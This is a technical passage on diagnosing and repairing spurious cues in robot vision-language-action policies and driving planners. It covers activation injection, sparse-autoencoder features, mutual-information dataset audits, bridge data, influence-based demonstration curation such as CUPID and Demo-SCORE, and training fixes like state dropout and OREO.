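They applied the method to π0, SmolVLA and the version of SmolVLA with an older vision-language model. In the early layers of all three, the images moved the action tokens towards the cue. In SmolVLA, later attention to the instruction reversed much of this movement, but in the policies that tended to follow the cue, the later correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

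SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint in the crossed test, so an early layer that responds to a cue is not a fault in itself. A developer who examined only the early layers would find the cue in all three policies and might try to fix a policy that doesn't act on it.

Attention weights add up to one, so knocking out attention to the images makes the action tokens attend more to everything else. Some of the measured effect may come from this increase. Knockout in one layer can also miss information that passes through another.

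### Injecting one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues extended activation patching from single predictions to whole rollouts. They recorded a VLA's activations while it carried out task A. They then gave it the scene and instruction for task B, and at every time step replaced some of its activations with the recorded ones. In π0.5, they replaced the output of the last two layers of the action expert.

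The policy counted as following the injected task if its direction of movement was closer to the recorded movement for task A than to the one for task B. The main rates exclude near-ties.

| Policy | Episodes | Follows the injected task | Same, with near-ties included | Completes the instructed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
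| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | not reported | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The result for π0.5 holds however ties are treated, but the result for X-VLA depends heavily on their treatment. For GR00T N1.5, the rate was only 6.7% when Grant and colleagues compared the velocity of the robot's hand and included ties. They attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to the way its action expert alternates with its vision-language model. But they replaced only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA, so the intervention may have been weaker.

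By the shape of the whole path, 87% of 338 π0.5 episodes were closer to the injected task. On long tasks the share was 46%, but that figure comes from only 24 episodes, and the injection cut many rollouts short.

Replacing activations could push a policy into a familiar movement just by disturbing it. To test this, Grant and colleagues injected random activations of the same size into π0.5. The movement was closer to task A's in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would produce. The random activations often made the robot fail, but they didn't make it carry out task A.

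The strength of the injection also mattered. A blend of 25% recorded activations and 75% of the policy's own redirected the robot in 4 of 35 episodes, and a 50/50 blend did so in 34 of 35.

They repeated the experiment on a UR10e, a physical robot arm, with π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. They used two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one.

| Condition | Stacks blocks when told to move the toy | Moves the toy when told to stack blocks |
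|---|---|---|
| Activations from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random activations of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight runs that didn't follow the injected toy task, the arm first reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 runs with injected activations, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them in the wrong order.

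### What injection shows about ordinary operation

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates and that the scene selects which movement it makes. Their injection results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the method replaces the last two layers of the action expert, leaving almost no later computation that could react to the new scene. They report that if the starting noise is also copied from the recorded run, the policy outputs exactly the recorded action. They copied the noise in the physical arm experiment, so it came close to replaying a recording. A replayed movement would go to the old position even if the policy normally tracks objects well.

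Without injection, the same policy reached for the moved object, so the experiment shows that the last layers contain movement commands for particular positions. A policy with no spurious cues might have the same kind of commands there, since its final layers also have to control where the arm moves.

The order of the injected steps matters less than it would if the robot were replaying a path. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded steps in one simulated test, the share of episodes that followed the injected task fell only from 100% to 87%. Their measure can therefore count an episode as following the task even when the robot doesn't retrace the path in order.

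Moving objects without injecting anything gives better evidence about how the policy normally works. Grant and colleagues cite results from *LIBERO-PRO* in which moving objects lowered π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. The drop is consistent with the policy having memorized positions, though a policy could also fail for other reasons when an object is somewhere unfamiliar.

An injection is more informative if it changes a small part of an early layer and leaves the rest of the network to respond to the scene. Grant and colleagues did this in their test with filler words, where they added back the information that the missing instruction would have supplied. For each task, they computed the average difference between the activations with the true instruction and those with the filler, then added it at one layer of π0.5's vision-language model.

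With the addition at layer 2, the policy completed 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 with the filler alone. It completed 6 with a random addition of the same size and 2 with the addition for a different task. Similar edits worked in three of the four other VLAs tested. These results show that the instruction helps select the task, at least when nothing else contradicts it.

This experiment also shows that the layer where a probe is most accurate can be the wrong one to edit. Probes identified the goal most accurately at layer 13 of the vision-language model (76.4%), but in early trials, edits worked at layers 2 and 5 and not at layers 9 and 13. Other parts of the network had probably already read the instruction by layer 13.

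A developer could adapt the method to a spurious cue, such as camera viewpoint, by adding the average difference between activations from two viewpoints with the same instruction. If this made the robot competently attempt the other task, and adding a random vector of the same size didn't, the viewpoint information at that layer would be affecting the choice of task.

### Splitting activations into features

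Patching and injection move whole sets of activations, which may contain many kinds of information. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because networks learn more features than they have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these features. In the version used by Grant and colleagues, it calculates

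z = TopK(W(h − b)) and ĥ = Wᵀz + b

Here h is the original activation and z is a longer list of features. TopK keeps the 64 largest values and sets the others to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts W and b to make ĥ close to h. A developer can then remove one feature by subtracting its contribution from h and see how the robot's behavior changes.

The first check is whether the policy still works when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activation. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenVLA often failed this check. At layer 16, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but success fell from 68% to zero. The paper attributes this to OpenVLA choosing each action from a fixed set of values, so that a small error can select the wrong one.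 In π0.5, success stayed above 95% at every layer tested.

Finding a relevant feature among thousands is harder. Jin and colleagues describe a separate study in which Swann and colleagues selected features by when and how strongly they activated, then labeled them by watching the matching video. Swann and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate general features from memorized ones. The memorized features would be a natural place to look for a spurious cue. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts features by similar statistics, such as the share of episodes in which a feature is active and how long it stays active. Grant and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues also used features to change which object π0.5 chose when it ran on a real robot without an instruction.

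Jin and colleagues object that a feature's activation may coincide with an event in the video without causing anything. Their method finds moments when the arm changes its movement and groups similar moments from different rollouts. It then ranks features by how sharply they change at those moments and tests the highest-ranked ones by setting each to zero.

| Location of the feature | Normal success | Top-ranked feature set to zero | Random feature set to zero |
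|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language model | about 97% | 94.2% to 96.0% | 95.8% to 96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0.0% to 15.2% | 73.0% to 95.7% |

The ranges cover the four layers tested in each part of π0.5. The collapse in the action expert shows that the policy needs those features, but gives little evidence of what they represent. Removing a feature chosen for one task reduced success on another task by nearly the same amount, so many of these features probably support movement in general.

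### When removing a feature changes nothing

The features in π0.5's vision-language model may still be important despite their small effects. When Jin and colleagues removed 16 random features together at its first layer, success on the LIBERO goal tasks fell from 97.8% to 8.0%. Removing the same number at layer 16 had almost no effect on those tasks.

Grant and colleagues found the same difficulty in five VLAs. They selected features associated with a concept, such as an object or a type of movement, and removed one at a time. The share of tests in which this had no effect on success ranged from 28% in SmolVLA to 92% in OpenVLA-OFT, with π0.5 at 54%. They think several features carry the same concept, so the others can make up for the missing one. Another possibility is that the policy doesn't use some of these features, and removing one feature can't distinguish the two explanations. Removing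 related features together helps, just as removing objects together helps in an input test when they have the same effect.

A robot's behavior can also change without affecting its success rate. Jin and colleagues amplified single features in π0.5's action expert by 50% and found two that made the robot lift a bowl 6 to 7 cm higher without causing any failures. One came from a random sample, not from their ranking. The most useful measurement for a spurious cue is therefore which task the robot attempts. If removing a feature in a crossed test makes the robot switch to the instructed task and perform it competently, the feature probably carried the cue's influence. Neither group planted a known cue, so their results don't show how reliably a sparse autoencoder would find one.

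A feature's apparent meaning is not enough either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) worked with individual neurons instead of training an autoencoder. They identified the words most closely associated with each neuron's output, then increased the activity of groups of neurons associated with words such as "fast" or "slow". In simulation, activating the "fast" groups made OpenVLA's arm move about 28% farther on average than activating the "slow" groups.

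Jin and colleagues tried the same method on a real robot that had to approach red or yellow chips. They used neurons associated with words for each color, but the results overlapped with those for random directions. Naming the color in the instruction worked better. With ten rollouts per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the result shows why a random control is necessary even when a neuron's meaning seems obvious.

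### Applying these methods to driving planners

Few studies have looked inside driving planners in this way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) investigates whether the features a planner uses to produce its path can be identified and linked to its driving. It notes that existing planners offer extra outputs or written explanations, but neither identifies those features. Methods developed for VLAs may work less well on planners without a language model. *Driving the Wrong Way* applies sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving models and arranges the features from general to specific.

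Activation patching doesn't depend on language, so a developer could use it to investigate a car that won't restart at a green light. They could run the planner on the same images with two speed readings, zero and walking pace, and patch the activations that come from the speed input from one run into the other. If this reproduces most of the difference in the planned path, the planner depends on the speed reading. If the planner receives several camera frames, the frames in each run need to match that run's speed.

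A probe is more informative than patching for finding out why the planner ignores the traffic light. If the planner's output is to stay still whether the light is red or green, the two runs don't differ, so patching has no difference to restore. If a probe can read the light's color from the planner's visual features, the planner detects the light but doesn't act on it, much as TransFuser had an accurate map of the road but made little use of it when planning. If even a flexible probe with plenty of training data can't read the color, the visual part of the network probably never learned to represent it, and changing how the planner uses speed won't be enough to make the car respond to the light.

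## Tracing the behavior to the demonstrations and changing the data

A cue that affects the policy's action must have predicted the expert's action in the demonstrations. To repair the data, a developer has to find out how the cue came to predict that action. One approach measures how strongly a suspected cue is associated with the task across the dataset, without any rollouts. If the developer has no cue in mind, another approach uses rollouts to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the policy's successes and failures.

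### Measuring how strongly a cue goes with a task

Xing and colleagues use normalized mutual information. The entropy H(u) measures how uncertain the value of u is, in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely tasks and 2 bits for four. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits by which knowing v reduces the uncertainty about u. If u is the task and v is the camera viewpoint, then

dependence = 2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

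This is 0 if the viewpoint carries no information about the task, and 1 if each determines the other.

Large robot datasets usually combine smaller ones from different laboratories. Xing and colleagues consider two equally large sub-datasets that have no tasks or viewpoints in common, and in which task and viewpoint vary independently. They prove that

dependence = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of four entropies, those of the task and the viewpoint in each sub-dataset. The viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset a demonstration came from and nothing else about the task, so I is exactly 1 bit. Over the whole dataset, the task's entropy is the average of its two entropies plus 1 bit for the choice of sub-dataset, and the same is true of the viewpoint. H(u) + H(v) is therefore C/2 + 2, and dividing 2 by this gives the formula.

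If each sub-dataset has one viewpoint and one object, C is 0 and the dependence is 1. If each has four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely object positions, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the dependence is 4/12, or 0.33.

The shortcut is still present despite the lower value. The viewpoint still identifies which group of four positions the object is in, so the mutual information is still 1 bit. The normalized value falls because the policy now has to learn more information about the task that the viewpoint doesn't provide.

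Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO with π0, MiniVLA and a diffusion policy that receives no instruction. Widening the range of viewpoints in each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, weakened the shortcut and raised success in new combinations above zero. The policies stopped following the viewpoint before they learned to do the task, so a change to the data can weaken the shortcut while success is still near zero. Adding object positions helped the two VLAs but not the diffusion policy.

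The formula doesn't explain why moving the viewpoints closer together helped, because under it two cameras a centimetre apart are as different as two on opposite sides of the table. Xing and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model in which, at the start of training, the weight on each input grows in proportion to that input's covariance with the action. Doubling the distance between the two viewpoints roughly doubles the viewpoint's covariance with the action, so the model learns to use the viewpoint sooner.

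### Connecting the sub-datasets with bridge data

In their real-robot experiment with π0, Xing and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of each of two tasks, using the left camera to film the robot putting a tissue bag on a plate and the right camera to film it putting a snack bag on a plate. They then swapped the viewpoints and scored each trial from video. A trial scored 1 if the robot clearly went for the wrong object, 0.5 if its behavior was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, successfully or not. The average shortcut score was 0.6, and the success rate was 0.2.

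They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 0.75. The table gives the dependence for this arrangement and several others, assuming all combinations present in the data are equally common.

| Demonstrations | Task entropy | Viewpoint entropy | Mutual information | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each from its own viewpoint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
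| The same, plus a third task from both viewpoints | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Two tasks, both from both viewpoints | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten tasks, five from each of two viewpoints | 3.32 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Ten tasks, each from its own viewpoint | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 1 |

The third object acts as a bridge between the sub-datasets. Each camera now films two tasks, so the policy has to use the instruction to tell them apart. The dependence is still 0.4 because the tissue bag and the snack bag each appear from only one side. If bridge data made up 20% of the demonstrations instead of half, the dependence would be 0.63.

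Ten trials per condition are too few to rule out occasional use of the shortcut. The bridge data also made the training set larger, which may explain part of the rise in success. The larger size is less likely to explain the fall in the shortcut score, because extra demonstrations from the original pairings would have left the viewpoint just as predictive.

Adding viewpoints without planning how they combine with tasks can make a policy generalize worse. Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints in LIBERO from two to ten but gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint, and MiniVLA's success in new combinations fell to zero. If each of the original viewpoints covered five tasks, the change raised the dependence between viewpoint and task from 0.46 to 1 (last two rows).

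Object positions need the same attention. *The Moving Eye* (Tang, Zhu et al., 2026) trained a policy to put pens in a holder, using many camera positions but keeping the holder still within each group of recordings. The policy succeeded 95.0% of the time with the holder in its training position and 71.9% with the holder shifted by one diameter. A policy trained with varied holder positions and some footage from a moving camera scored 91.9% and 90.6% on the same two tests. The varied holder positions may explain most of the improvement on the shifted holder, but the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the camera's movement.

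The same study suggests that bridge data can come from a task whose data is easier to collect. A policy trained to pick up five kinds of object from one fixed camera succeeded 43% of the time when the camera moved. Success rose to 83% when half of the training data came from the pen task, with varied viewpoints. But moving footage works best as a supplement to static views. On the pen task, the policy scored 54.8% when trained only on moving footage, 80.5% when trained only on varied static views, and 89.0% when trained on a mix of one part moving to three parts static.

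### Auditing a dataset

To audit a dataset, a developer labels each demonstration with its task and every factor that might act as a cue, such as camera, background, lighting, operator and date. Counting how often each task occurs with each value of a factor shows how strongly the task and that factor are associated.

Small datasets show some dependence by chance. If 100 demonstrations pair ten tasks with ten viewpoints at random, the calculation typically gives about 0.2, although the true value is 0. Repeatedly shuffling the viewpoint labels and recalculating after each shuffle shows how large a value chance alone would produce.

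Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the dependence for sub-datasets that overlap, but the proof works only if each shared task or viewpoint is equally common in both. Suppose two laboratories use the same two cameras and the same two objects. The first uses the left camera 90% of the time and, independently, the mug 90% of the time. The second uses each 10% of the time, also independently. The overlap is complete, so the limit is 0, but the actual dependence is 0.32. Counting how often each camera appears with each object avoids this error.

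A collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, which contains more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories, rarely has such labels. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its sub-datasets by comparing image features from the first frame of each episode. Images within a sub-dataset were much more alike than those in ordinary vision datasets, and the sub-datasets hardly overlapped. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset. In simulation, three policies trained on the collection were instructed to put a spoon on a towel, but they reached for a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

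Separate clusters of images are not always a problem. In one sub-dataset, Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so it offered no shortcut. In another, from a Berkeley laboratory, people's activity changed the background over time while the tasks also changed, so the background became linked to the tasks. Image features can reveal such clusters but not which cue a policy uses, which Xing and colleagues list as a limitation of their work.

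High dependence also doesn't prove that a policy uses the cue, because policies trained on the same demonstrations differ in how much they rely on it. The audit identifies cues worth testing by intervention.

### Synthetic viewpoints and objects

If recording new demonstrations is too expensive, a developer can edit the old ones. Kim and colleagues list synthetic viewpoints among the standard ways to fix the data. Xing and colleagues used an image model called ZeroNVS to generate a right-camera version of every left-camera image and a left-camera version of every right-camera image. Training π0 on the resulting data reduced the shortcut score from 0.6 to 0.15 and raised success from 0.2 to 0.55.

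Each task now appears from both viewpoints, so the dependence is nominally 0, lower than with the bridge data. The bridge data still gave better results, though with so few trials the difference could be chance. Visible flaws in the generated images may be one reason. A real left-camera image always shows the tissue-bag task, while a generated one always shows the snack-bag task. A policy that can tell real images from generated ones could therefore keep relying on the viewpoint, and it receives only real images when deployed. Passing the original images through the same model, without changing the viewpoint, would make the two sets harder to tell apart.

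Xing and colleagues also swapped objects between scenes. They cut the target object out of each image, filled in the background, pasted a different object in its place, and put the original object elsewhere in the scene as a distraction. This reduced shortcut behavior in simulation and on a real robot. They measured shortcut behavior instead of success in these tests because it was difficult to cut out objects and fill in backgrounds precisely. The recorded movement also limits the method, since a grasp that suits a banana may not suit the watermelon pasted over it.

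### Influence functions

When nobody has labeled the relevant cue, the developer can work backwards from the policy's failures. The direct method is to retrain the policy without each demonstration in turn and see how its performance changes, but 120 demonstrations would require 120 training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. *TUCO* (2026), which applies them to simulated demonstrations, describes the idea as slightly changing the weight of one training example and calculating the effect on a chosen score:

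influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ describes how the example's training loss changes with the network's parameters, and ∇f describes how the score changes with them. H now stands for the curvature of the total training loss, which determines how far the parameters move when one example gains weight.

Suppose a policy has one parameter, the height at which its gripper closes. Four demonstrations close the gripper at 0, 0, 0 and 4 cm, so training with squared error gives 1 cm. The correct height is 0, and the score is minus the squared height, so the policy scores −1. The formula predicts that removing the 4 cm demonstration would raise the score by 1.5 and that removing one of the others would lower it by 0.5. The true changes are +1 and −0.78. The predictions are the wrong size, but their signs and order are right, which is enough for choosing what to remove.

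### How CUPID scores demonstrations

A robot's success depends on the physical world as well as on the network, so a developer can't calculate ∇f for it directly. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, solve this problem with a method from reinforcement learning:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it and record each rollout's return R, which is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure.
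3. For every action in a rollout and every action in a demonstration, estimate whether giving the demonstrated action more weight would make the rollout action more likely.
4. Add up these influences for each demonstration and rollout, multiply the total by R, and average over the rollouts.
5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrain.

In symbols, for rollouts of length T,

score = average over rollouts of (R / T) × Σ Σ A

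A = −∇log π(a′|s′) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(s, a)

where (s′, a′) is a state and action from the rollout and (s, a) is a pair from the demonstration. A demonstration gets a low score if it mainly supports the actions that the policy took in failed rollouts. For example, if its total influence per step is 2 in each of three failures and 1 in one success, its score is (−2 − 2 − 2 + 1) / 4 = −1.25.

Diffusion policies don't directly provide the probability of an action, so they need a further approximation. Agia and colleagues first considered substituting the training loss, but the demonstrated actions that this ranked as most influential rarely resembled the rollout. They instead used the average squared size of the network's output, which earlier work on image generators had found more accurate.

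### The bookshelf task

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on a real robot arm that had to take a book from a shelf. The robot should pull the book out horizontally if it is alone, but vertically if another book lies on top, so that the upper book doesn't fall. The 120 demonstrations contained each movement equally often, but the background was not balanced.

| Scene | Correct movement | Demonstrations |
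|---|---|---|
| Book alone, white background | Horizontal | 60 |
| Book on top, white background | Vertical | 20 |
| Book on top, dark background | Vertical | 40 |
| Book alone, dark background | Horizontal | 0 |

With a white background, 75% of the demonstrations pull horizontally. The policy often pulled horizontally in tests with that background, even with a book on top, and succeeded in 44% of 25 rollouts. CUPID removed half of the demonstrations, disproportionately horizontal pulls against white, and the retrained policy succeeded in 84%. The increase from 11 to 21 successes out of 25 is unlikely to be due to chance.

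A mutual-information audit would give a dependence of 0.48 between background and movement if someone had labeled the background. It would also give a dependence of 1 between the upper book and movement, because the upper book is the true cause. The audit can't distinguish a true cause from a spurious cue, so the developer has to.

The removed demonstrations were all correct, but there were too many of them relative to the others. Removing them also can't supply the missing combination, horizontal pulls against a dark background. If the developer kept only 20 of the 60 horizontal pulls against white and recorded 40 new ones against a dark background, each background would have equal numbers of both movements, and the dependence between background and movement would be 0.

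### Why a classifier of failed states blamed the wrong feature

*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) introduces Demo-SCORE, which also uses rollouts to select demonstrations. It trains a small classifier to predict whether a state came from a successful or a failed rollout. It scores each demonstration by its states' average predicted probability of success, discards demonstrations that score below a threshold and retrains the policy. To keep the classifier from fitting the quirks of one policy, Demo-SCORE uses rollouts from several stages of the policy's training and tests the classifier on rollouts from the last stage.

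This works well if failures come from an unreliable technique that is visible in the robot's state, such as grasping a strawberry from above. On a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, average success rose from 79.9% to 94.4%, and it still reached 92.0% with fewer than 100 rollouts in total. On four real-robot tasks, success rose by 15 to 40 percentage points.

In the bookshelf test, the policy failed mostly when the upper book was present, so the classifier could use the book to distinguish successes from failures. It couldn't use the background, which was white in every rollout. Agia and colleagues report that Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute the failures to the upper book. This makes it likely to discard demonstrations with an upper book, which are the only ones that show the vertical pull. If it discarded the 20 of these with a white background, the spurious correlation between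 a white background and a horizontal pull would become perfect.

CUPID avoids this mistake because it measures which demonstrations made the failed action more likely. The failed action was a horizontal pull against white, and demonstrations of the same movement in the same setting increased its likelihood the most.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages Demo-SCORE, since Agia and colleagues used their own version with 25 rollouts from a single stage of training. But more rollouts of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because they would all have had the same background. Rollouts with both backgrounds would have given the classifier a chance to detect the background's effect.

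Demo-SCORE also needs both successes and failures. In another of Agia and colleagues' tasks, a robot had learned to slide a bin under a shelf, but a change in the bin's weight distribution made every attempt fail, so Demo-SCORE had no successes to learn from. CUPID removed enough sliding demonstrations that the retrained policy picked the bin up more often instead, and this policy succeeded in at least 84% of rollouts.

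### Costs and blind spots

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-information audit | Labels for the task and each suspected cue | Labeling every demonstration | Any cue without a label |
| Demo-SCORE | Successful and failed rollouts | 400 rollouts in the main simulated tests, though fewer than 100 can be enough | A cause present in every rollout |
| CUPID | Rollouts and access to the network's gradients | 25 to 100 rollouts, plus about as much computation as training the policy | Effects of demonstrations in combination |

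CUPID's result depends on which situations the rollouts include. If the bookshelf rollouts had contained only single books against a white background, the policy would have succeeded by pulling horizontally, and the demonstrations that caused the fault would have received high scores. So the rollouts need to include cases where the cue and the task conflict, as in a crossed test.

CUPID also produces a ranking, not an explanation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents CUPID as a way to diagnose failures after deployment, but the researchers knew to look for the background cue because they had planted it. A developer without that knowledge would have to compare the lowest-ranked demonstrations with the rest, notice the white background, and then test its effect by changing only the background.

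The scores treat the effects of demonstrations as additive, so they can underrate demonstrations that teach the same wrong movement, just as removing objects one at a time can miss duplicate causes. The developer also has to decide how many demonstrations to remove. On one simulated task, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance, but on another, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

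Influence estimates can be unreliable too. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) found that applying influence functions directly to robot demonstrations gave noisy results and tended to select redundant data. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, report that methods that train on the candidate demonstrations select different ones when the random seed changes. They compared three such methods on selecting old demonstrations to help a small pretrained policy, Octo-Small, learn new tasks. The methods took between 13 and 505 minutes per task to select the data, and success rates ranged from 29.8% to 33.4%, compared with 30.9% for random selection. The paper's method, PICKER, selects data without training by comparing the direction of the policy's errors on old and new demonstrations. It took about 2 minutes and reached 35.3%.

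That study didn't include CUPID or a planted spurious cue, but its random baseline is a useful precaution. A developer can retrain one policy without the lowest-ranked demonstrations and another without an equal number chosen at random. If both improve equally, the ranking didn't contribute to the improvement.

For large models, Agia and colleagues suggest calculating influence with a small policy and using the selected data to train the large one. This improved π0 on the bin task and on a knot-tying task. They attribute the improvement to removing demonstrations that would harm any policy. The bookshelf demonstrations would not harm every policy, and they didn't test π0 on the bookshelf task. A large model may rely on a different cue from the small one, so the selection may not transfer.

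### When more demonstrations cannot remove the cue

In the brake-light example, the dependence between the light and the expert's next action is 0.81. Recording more ordinary drives would not change this, because the driver's braking turns on the light. Editing the recorded images so that the light is on or off at random would reduce the dependence to zero without changing the view of the road.

Past motion is harder to randomise, because the policy needs the true speed to control the car. If the developer can't separate the cue from the action in the data, the remaining option is to change the training objective.

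## Changing the training so that the policy stops using the cue

The best way to change the training depends on what the diagnosis has established.

| What the diagnosis found | Repair | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The cue is a separate input, such as speed | Remove it or hide it at random | The name of the input |
| The policy infers its previous action from its history | Remove leftover information about that action | The recorded previous actions |
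| The cue is part of the image | Hide objects at random, or guide the network's attention | Nothing more, or a person's gaze, markers or descriptions |
| The scene replaces the instruction | Make the visual cue less reliable, or reward use of the instruction | Task labels, or varied data |
| The driving context misleads the planner | Adjust for the context | A trained planner's features |
| The cue is unknown, but an expert can answer questions | Label the policy's own rollouts | The expert's time |

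### Hiding a separate input

If the policy doesn't need the input, the developer can remove it, as with the masked dashboard. If the input is useful, as speed is, a common compromise is to hide it in a random share of the training examples. PlanTF, a driving planner from 2024, applied this method, called state dropout, to the car's own state. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classes state dropout as a heuristic remedy for spurious correlations.

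The brake-light example shows how random hiding can work. Suppose training blanks the light in half of the images, and a blanked light looks the same as an unlit one. The light is off in 80% of steps, and the expert brakes in 1.25% of those. It is on but hidden in another 10%, and the expert brakes in 95% of those. The chance of braking when the light looks dark is therefore (0.01 + 0.095) / 0.9, or about 12%, instead of 1.25%. If the hazard detector also fires, the chance rises to 76%, compared with 23% without hiding, so the most accurate policy now brakes. Hiding the light in slightly more than 12% of the images would be enough to make it brake in this case.

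This works only if the network can't distinguish a hidden light from an unlit one. If it can, it may learn to detect hazards when the light is hidden and copy the light when it is visible. The light is always visible when the policy is deployed, so the policy would never start to brake. De Haan and colleagues did tell their network which inputs were hidden, but their mask search then hid the cue permanently. A developer who wants to keep the input should hide it during training by replacing it with a plausible value rather than a special marker.

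Hiding an input also removes any useful information in it. Wen and colleagues gave policies for simulated robots only the joint positions, so a policy needed two successive observations to work out the robot's speed. Without the earlier observation, the average reward fell from 820 to −38 for HalfCheetah and from 1750 to 1300 for Ant, a four-legged robot. In five of six tasks, random dropout on the earlier observation gave a lower average reward than always keeping it. Wen and colleagues note that this use of dropout came from a setting where the cue was a single input, whereas in these tasks the previous action had to be inferred from many joint positions.

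### Removing the previous action from the features

Wen and colleagues' own method keeps the history but is designed to remove what it reveals about the previous action. It splits the policy into an encoder, which turns the observations into a list of features, and a decoder, which turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the features. Training adjusts the encoder to make the decoder's actions more accurate and the adversary's predictions less accurate.

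The expert usually repeats an action, so removing all information about the previous action from the features would also remove most of the information about the next one. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the correct next action. The adversary then already has the information that the two actions share, so the encoder gains nothing by removing it and only has to remove any other information about the previous action.

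The quantity to optimise is

L(F(e), aₜ) + λ × KL − α × L(D(μ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

Here L is the prediction error, F is the decoder, D is the adversary, and aₜ and aₜ₋₁ are the expert's current and previous actions. The encoder outputs the mean μ and spread of a distribution, and the features e are drawn at random from it. The encoder and decoder minimise the whole expression, while the adversary maximises it by making its own error small. The KL term is an information bottleneck, which penalises the amount of information the features carry.

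The table gives average rewards for the six robots, with DAgger's expert queries for comparison.

| Robot | Cloning with history | Random dropout on history | Adversarial removal | DAgger, 100 answers | DAgger, 1,000 answers | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1750 | 830 | 2150 | 2090 | 2240 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 223 | 1086 | 978 | 1120 | 1780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 283 | 1296 | 701 | 2170 | 2428 |
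| HalfCheetah | 820 | 406 | 1250 | 1080 | 1270 | 1336 |
| Reacher | −64 | −80 | −54 | −52 | −15 | −10 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 577 | 671 | 688 (100,000 answers) | 812 (500,000 answers) | 4963 |

Adversarial removal beat ordinary cloning on every robot, but all the imitation-trained policies did badly on Humanoid, so something other than copying must also have been wrong there. On some robots, much of the gain came from the information bottleneck alone. On HalfCheetah, a policy trained with the bottleneck and no adversary scored 1260.

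The repaired policies were worse at predicting the expert's actions. On Hopper, the version with the adversary but no bottleneck had more than ten times the held-out error of ordinary cloning (0.0095 compared with 0.0009), but it earned a reward of 683, compared with 293 for ordinary cloning. A developer who selected policies by held-out error would have rejected the repaired policy.

Wen and colleagues report that the improvement was not yet significant when the policy received images. Later methods for camera-based policies take other approaches. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* gives more weight to the moments when the expert changes action. In the brake-light example, weighting those steps at least 3.3 times as heavily as the others would make braking the better guess when the light is off and the hazard detector fires. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning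 via Residual Action Prediction* uses the history to predict the change in action instead of the action itself. StableDrive, a more recent alternative, uses history selectively.

### Hiding whole objects in the image

Ordinary dropout hides scattered units in a network, so the units around a hidden one can still reveal the cue. OREO, the method that Park, Seo and colleagues propose in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, hides whole objects instead. It works in two stages:

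1. Train a network to compress and reconstruct the images, assigning each part of an image to one of 512 codes. Parts that look alike, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to receive the same or similar codes.
2. Train the policy by behavioral cloning. For each image, drop each code with probability 0.5, which hides every part of the image that has that code.

The developer doesn't need to know which object is the cue to use OREO. In the 27 Atari games with the planted digit, OREO raised the average score from 73% to 106% of a human player's. The median rose less, from 44% to 51%, so a few games account for much of the average gain. Hiding random square blocks of features raised the average to 92% and the median to 50%, which means much of the benefit doesn't depend on finding objects.

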